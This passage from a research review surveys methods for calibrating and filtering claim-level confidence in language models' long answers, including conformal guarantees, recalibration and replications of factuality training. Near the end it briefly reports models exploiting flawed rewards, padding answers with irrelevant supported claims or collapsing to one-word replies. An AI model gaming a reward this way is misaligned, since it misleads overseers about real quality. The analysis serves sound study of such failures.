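To test whether the doubts were justified, the researchers turned each one into a short question, such as when a company was founded, and asked the model to answer it. A doubt counted as accurate if it was specific and the model got the question wrong. In biographies, 81% of Mistral's doubts were accurate, compared with 77% when the researchers asked the untrained model to express uncertainty. Most of the original biography claims were false, so even randomly placed doubts might have scored fairly well. The gain on LongFact, from 30% with prompting to 55% with training, is better evidence that training helped. Still, almost half of the trained model's doubts on LongFact were either vague or about facts it could supply when asked directly.

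Training also made the doubts more specific. Prompted models tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, while trained models wrote that they were unsure of a particular date. A Llama model trained on data built from Mistral's answers did slightly worse than one trained on data built from its own, with 69.2% accuracy on biographies instead of 71.4%. This fits the idea that the training data has to reflect the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

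*UNCLE* (2025) is a benchmark for answers that express uncertainty in their wording. It has short and long questions with reference answers, and it evaluates expressions of uncertainty claim by claim, whereas many earlier evaluations used a single confidence score for each response.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, use numbers instead of phrases. They train a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, which software can read and a product could hide or display. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score c earns a reward that depends on the sentence's factuality f, as judged by a fact-checking model. Apart from scaling constants, the reward is

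> f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

A sentence with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.11 if it is true and −2.30 if it is false, so the confidence reward penalizes confident errors much more than cautious ones. It doesn't penalize a sentence for being false if its confidence is low.

Scoring whole sentences avoids splitting them into claims, but the scores are ambiguous in the same way as a single score for a whole biography. A score of 0.5 can mean that half of the sentence is correct or that the sentence has an even chance of being entirely true.

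Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In one test, the models wrote and scored their own answers. In the other, they scored the sentences of a fixed text, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that the method is better calibrated than consistency methods. They also report that it runs 20 times as fast, because the model scores its answer as it writes and doesn't have to generate more answers.

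### Confident wording in current chatbots

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the responses on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

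Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers had the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not yet happened. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

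Other answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. If a chatbot's answers varied like this when it was asked the question 20 times, its consistency-based confidence would be well below 1, and an unhedged answer would be unfaithful in Yona and colleagues' sense. Full Fact did not measure confidence, though, and answers can also change over ten weeks because a company updates its model or a search returns different pages.

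Some of these errors would be hard to prevent with better-calibrated hedges. Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that also included 1 August. The subtraction was correct, so the model may well have been confident in the result. For the asylum payment, a date ("as of early 2025") would warn readers more effectively than "probably". Full Fact also found that chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, an error they could avoid by naming the place.

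The 22 questions are too few to establish how often chatbots are confidently wrong, and they concern public information, not long biographies. But the answers show that widely used products still state false claims without hedging.

### How readers respond to hedges

People attach different probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely". Yona and colleagues compared their automatic judge with a 2023 survey of how people interpret such phrases and found general agreement, though the survey responses for each phrase varied. Band and colleagues' model largely avoids the problem by writing percentages. They suggest studying how closely people and models agree on vaguer expressions, and perhaps adapting the wording to different groups of users.

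Their human readers also had the unusual task of forecasting an answer using only the paragraph. Someone skimming a chatbot's reply may not notice the hedges. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, a report on research by the Open Data Institute, describes people's tendency to follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system over their own judgment. However, Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce overreliance on language models.

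Readers may also find heavily hedged answers less useful. Yang and colleagues had people rate biographies for helpfulness and fluency. The biographies came from the original model, a version prompted to express doubt, and two versions trained with targets of 20% and 60% uncertain claims. The 20% version was rated the most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the original. Raters said it helped to know when an important fact, such as a birth date, was missing. At 60%, both ratings fell noticeably. The ratings measure how helpful an answer seemed, not whether readers ended up with fewer false beliefs.

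Hedging every claim is also unhelpful, because it doesn't show readers which claims to check. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, 4 of them false, and the model writes "probably" before every one. Readers who take "probably" to mean an 80% chance are perfectly calibrated, but if they check 6 claims at random, they will find only 1.2 errors on average. If the model instead hedges only 6 claims, including 3 of the false ones, readers who check those 6 will find 3 errors. The fourth is among the 14 unhedged claims, which readers are least likely to check.

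## Filtering and training with claim-level confidence

Hedging leaves a doubtful claim in the answer. When confidence in a claim is very low, deleting it may serve the reader better. Developers can delete doubtful claims after the model answers or train the model to leave them out.

### Deleting doubtful claims

The simplest procedure is to score every claim, drop those below a threshold, and have a language model rewrite the rest as continuous text. Bouchard and colleagues tried thresholds that removed between 10% and 90% of the claims. Filtering raised the share of correct claims for all five of their models on both sets of prompts. Dropping the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised it from 0.72 to about 0.90. Dropping half at random would have left it at 0.72, and a perfect ranking would have raised it to 1.

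The filter also removes a lot of true information. Of every 100 original claims, about 72 were correct and 28 were wrong. After filtering, about 45 correct and 5 wrong claims remained, so the filter removed more correct claims (27) than wrong ones (23).

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the reader values completeness. F1@K would fall from 0.71 to 0.58 with K = 26, the median number of claims that Song and colleagues used for biographies. With K = 10, it would rise from 0.84 to 0.95, because the shorter biography would still have full recall.

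The claims that remain after filtering may also be less interesting, because consistency-based confidence is higher for general remarks than for minor facts. If one threshold applies to all biographies, those of obscure people lose the most claims, perhaps nearly all of them.

Deleting claims requires a good ranking but not good calibration. Bouchard and colleagues set their thresholds by percentile, so only the order of the scores mattered. Even PageRank scores, which are useless as probabilities, can work for this purpose.

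Calibration matters when someone wants to set the threshold according to how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose a false claim does three times as much harm as a true claim does good. A claim is then worth keeping only if its chance of being true is above 75%, and a score of 0.75 corresponds to that chance only if the scores are calibrated.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

A percentile threshold gives no assurance about the next answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a guarantee even if the scores are badly calibrated. The user first picks a tolerated error rate, α. The procedure then has four steps:

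1. Collect n calibration questions, have the model answer them, and label every claim in the answers as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. This is the confidence of the answer's most confident false claim, or 0 if it has none.
3. Sort these n numbers and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In every new answer, delete all claims whose confidence is at or below that number.

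Suppose there are nine calibration answers and α is 0.2, so k is 8. If the nine numbers are 0, 0.35, 0.40, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.95, the threshold is the eighth, 0.83. The filter would remove false claims at 0.4 and 0.7 from a new answer but keep a false claim at 0.9.

The guarantee is

> Pr(every remaining claim in a new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof uses the same number for the new answer, the highest confidence among its false claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, this number is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten numbers are sorted. It has an 8/10 probability of being among the lowest eight, in which case the threshold removes all the new answer's false claims.

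This argument works only if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions and the new one would not change any probabilities. A developer who calibrates on questions about celebrities and then answers questions about minor composers breaks this condition and loses the guarantee.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4, mostly by asking GPT-4 itself which claims were least certain. The method kept most of the claims and raised the share of answers without errors from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems.

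The guarantee concerns the average over many questions, so it does not give any particular biography an 80% chance of being free of errors. It also does not limit the number of errors in the other 20% of answers. The labels in step 1 determine which claims count as true, and Mohri and Hashimoto allow these labels to come from experts, crowd workers or an automatic checker. A checker that rejects many supported claims, as VeriScore does, would raise the threshold and cause more claims to be deleted than necessary.

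The method also judges each claim separately, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) makes explicit when it restates the rule. It can therefore delete the sentence that introduces a person's company but keep a later one about the company's bankruptcy.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given reference documents and found that strict targets often left answers empty. If half of the answers are empty and the overall success rate is 80%, only 60% of the non-empty answers are free of errors. The researchers therefore propose reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough to answer the question. They also found that the guarantee failed when the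 test questions differed from the calibration questions or when misleading material was present.

Even when no answers are empty, a guarantee that whole answers are correct is hard to meet. After filtering removed half the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, each had about 12 or 13 left, and 90% of those were correct. If errors were independent, only about 27% of these biographies would be entirely correct. Raising that to 80% would require about 98% of the remaining claims to be correct.

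### A threshold that adapts to the question

A single threshold can meet its target on average while being too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured this with 300 answers in each of eight categories. They measured confidence with claim-conditioned probability, labeled the claims with GPT-4o, and set a target of 80%. The table shows the share of answers whose remaining claims were all true, for the categories where the single threshold was furthest from the target.

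| Model | Category | One threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Their method splits the calibration questions into two sets. It uses the first to train a small neural network to predict, from a question's wording, how strict the threshold for that question should be. It then divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, which puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, and uses the second set to find a single threshold for the rescaled scores. If the network predicts badly, the balance between categories gets worse, but the overall guarantee still holds because the network was not trained on the second set.

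The average distance from the 80% target across the eight categories fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. However, the results for single categories varied more between random splits of the data, so a developer with one calibration set may not get figures this close to 80%.

The adaptive threshold removed about as many correct claims as the single threshold did, 82% of Mistral's and 81% of Gemma's. Only about 19% of Mistral's claims and 14% of Gemma's were false before filtering, yet meeting the guarantee cut these smaller models' long answers to an average of 3.7 and 4.8 claims, respectively. Mohri and Hashimoto kept far more claims, probably because GPT-4's confidence separated true claims from false ones better, though their answers and labels also differed.

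### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps every claim but changes its confidence score. A developer uses a set of claims labeled true or false to fit a curve that maps raw confidences to calibrated ones, then applies the curve to new claims. Two common methods adjust the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, while Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another.

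With a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Temperature scaling can only move scores toward 0.5 or away from it, so it cannot correct a model whose claims at 0.9 are mostly false. Platt scaling can correct such a model because it also adds a constant, which shifts all the scores in one direction.

Abbasli and colleagues tested Platt scaling and temperature scaling on short questions. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling of whole-answer probabilities lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.013 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.044 to 0.010 for Mistral 7B. Temperature scaling lowered it from 0.310 to 0.044 for Qwen2.5 7B. But Platt scaling raised the ECEs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from about 0.1 to 0.232. Their own method, which scores and rescales single claims, was just as uneven. Its ECE was 0.006 for GPT-4o but 0.200 for Llama, whose unscaled whole-answer probabilities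 had an ECE of 0.046.

The claim-level method did badly on TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a misconception or a false premise. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with this method, compared with 0.118 with temperature scaling of the whole answer. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o accepting the false premise and confidently writing claims that follow from it. Rescaling cannot correct this because it gives true and false claims with the same raw score, such as 0.9, the same new score.

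The argument is sound, but the paper's figures do not fit it, because the researchers seem to have labeled nearly every TruthfulQA claim as true. An ECE of 0.412 would then mean GPT-4o's confidence was far too low, not too high. The experiment shows that calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another, but it is poor evidence about why.

Recalibration also doesn't improve deletion. Both curves normally keep the claims in the same order, so a filter that drops the lowest-scoring half would still drop the same claims. Abbasli and colleagues found that scaling left the average error rate of Llama's accepted TriviaQA answers unchanged at 0.523.

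### Training confidence apart from factuality

Because a filter depends on the confidences it is given, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to produce better ones. The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. A program drops the claims with confidence below 0.8, and the model writes the final answer from those that remain, with their confidences shown. This method removes doubtful claims, whereas methods that train a model to hedge change the wording of those claims.

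The training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format from about 3,000 examples in which a larger Llama model corrected the confidences to match VeriScore's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to its reasoning.

The second stage trains only the confidences. The larger model takes an answer and revises the confidences that don't match VeriScore's verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the revised version. Because both versions contain the same claims, the smaller model cannot learn to prefer one for its facts.

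In the third stage, reinforcement learning improves the claims themselves. The reward for an answer is

> the sum, over its claims, of (1 if the claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.6

An extra claim with probability p of being supported adds p − 0.6 to the reward on average, so including it raises the expected reward only if p is above 0.6. This is stricter than F1@K, which can reward a claim that is probably false. Training applies the reward only to the words of the claims, not the confidences, to preserve what the model learned in the second stage.

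Liu and Wang also tried training factuality and calibration together, with a reward that combined factuality and a Brier score. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims became correct as training went on, so high confidence was usually appropriate. GRPO, their training method, also compares several complete answers to the same prompt, and these differ much more in factuality than in calibration. On FactBench, joint training reached almost the same accuracy as three-stage training (83.9% against 84.4%) but a lower AUROC (0.62 against 0.67).

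With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on LongFact rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. Accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the confidence scores got slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.676 and ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189. If all of that error is overconfidence, the trained model's average confidence was about 0.85, although only two thirds of its claims were correct. Liu and Wang point out that the untrained model had an easier task, because it was usually wrong and could score well with uniformly low confidence. That may explain its lower ECE, but not its higher AUROC.

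Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from deleting low-confidence claims. On biographies, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% in the second stage, which changes the confidences but not the claims. The most likely reason is that the new confidences put more of the false claims below the 0.8 cutoff. The untrained model's claims were not filtered in the comparison, although its confidences ranked biography claims at least as well. Measuring how much training adds to filtering alone would require deleting the untrained model's low-confidence claims too.

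The comparison has other weaknesses. VeriScore extracted the claims from the untrained model's answers, while the trained model listed its own, and how an answer is split into claims can affect its score. VeriScore also produced both the training labels and the test grades. The paper's largest figure, a 39.9% relative improvement on biographies, comes from comparing its result with one copied from Chen and colleagues, who graded their model separately.

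### Marking the reliable steps in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to the model's reasoning. The researchers had models reason about a question and used VeriScore to find the share of supported claims in each step. They labeled steps above a threshold "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then revised the original answer to rely only on the reliable steps and add nothing new. In a check of 1,000 answers, the revisions raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the revised answers contained only information from the original.

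The models were then trained on the labeled reasoning and the revised answers. The table shows average F1@K over five prompt sets, along with results for reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore as reward | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
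| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Further training the two smallest Qwen models to imitate Qwen3-14B added another 1.5 to 2.9 points. Training models to decline whole questions did very badly on this measure, cutting Llama's score to 24.2.

The labels account for only part of the improvement. Training Llama on the revised answers without the labels in the reasoning still raised its average score to 67.8, achieving about 60% of the full gain. For Qwen3-14B, the share was about 40%. The rest seems to depend on the labels. In a further experiment, switching "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter, so the model uses the labels to decide what to include.

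The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, although their reasoning shrank by no more than 13%. F1@K only partly reflects the resulting loss of supported claims, because it gives no credit for those beyond the K-th. The method, like filtering, makes answers more accurate partly by shortening them.

The labels are also a crude measure of confidence. Each label is binary and covers a whole reasoning step, which may contain several claims. The paper calls its labels calibrated, but it tests them with AUC, which measures ranking rather than calibration.

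### Rewards for factuality alone

The most direct way to train a model for factuality is to reward supported claims and ignore confidence. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for precision learns to write short answers, and that one also rewarded for the number of correct facts can add irrelevant ones, as in the answer about Leon Wildes.

Their reward therefore has three parts:

> S / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

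S is again the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The constants λ and μ set the balance among the three. Across six sets of prompts, the trained model's share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's on average, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. A judge preferred its answers slightly more often than the original model's.

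This reward doesn't train the model to report its confidence. The model may well learn to omit doubtful claims, but a reader can't tell which of the remaining claims are the least reliable.

### Five methods on the same model

Papers on factuality training usually report large gains, but each uses its own model, prompts and scoring. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original settings and then on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. FLAME trains a model on its own answers and then on preferences for the more precise ones. FactAlign learns from labels on whole answers and on sentences. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and, to a lesser extent, admissions of ignorance. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and adds that estimate to the prompt. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the fifth method, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

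None of the published results fully replicated. FLAME again produced more factual biographies, but it also reduced helpfulness. The FactAlign paper had reported a gain of 24.8 points in F1@100. In the replication, FactAlign's published model scored only 2.7 points higher than its starting point, and a model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves scored 2.6 points lower than its starting point.

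The table shows the long answers on the common model. "Varied" refers to 248 questions on many subjects, and the supported-claim counts are averages per answer.

| Training | Supported claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, varied | Precision, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 19.9 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 18.2 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 18.1 | 59.8% |
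| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 20.8 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 17.6 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% |

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. Only two gains were statistically significant, and both appeared only when irrelevant claims earned no credit. FactGRPO raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017, and FAITH raised precision but shortened its biographies to a few words. On short questions, no method gained significantly, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 25 points with FAITH and about 18 with FactGRPO.

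Amatya and colleagues trace these failures mostly to the rewards. FAITH was trained on short reference answers and learned to write one-word replies. KnowRL's reward checks for a format and a reference answer that long prompts lack, and its answers became longer and less precise. FactGRPO's reward gives full credit to supported claims that don't address the question, and 36% of its biographies contained such claims.

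Even the precision part of FactGRPO's reward favors longer answers. An answer with a single claim scores 1/2 if that claim is supported, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 20/21, although both are perfectly precise. The third part should penalize padding, but it had little influence on the total reward. The choice between reinforcement learning and training on fixed preferences made little difference, perhaps because an earlier round of supervised training had already determined the format and length of the answers.

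### How far the negative result reaches

The comparison on a common model covers only Llama 3.1 8B, which Amatya and colleagues trained through adapters (small sets of added weights) rather than by changing all its weights. They trained each version once, for less time than in the original papers. For FactGRPO in its original setting, they ran a tenth of the published training, so they describe their result as a limit on what that much training achieves, not a refutation. In *Only Say What You Know*, reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward did improve Llama 3.1 8B, by 6.4 points, so longer training might also have produced gains in the reproduction.

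Amatya and colleagues did not test Liu and Wang's method or the one in *Only Say What You Know*. The most similar method they tested is FAITH, which estimates what a model knows from how consistently it answers a question. But FAITH makes one estimate per question and trains on short answers, which seems to be why its biographies were so poor. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against methods that attach a confidence to each claim.

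The doubts about measurement also apply to both confidence-based methods, which use VeriScore for training and grading. VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even when they are irrelevant. Liu and Wang's training checks relevance, but with only an 8-billion-parameter model. *Only Say What You Know* has some protection against padding because its training answers add almost nothing to the originals. Both papers report clear gains, as the papers on the five methods did, but no independent team appears to have reproduced either result.

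Filtering claims after generation is less prone to these problems. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model cannot learn to exploit a reward, and every claim that remains was already in the original answer. The gains still depend on the checker and on how useful a shorter answer is to the reader.
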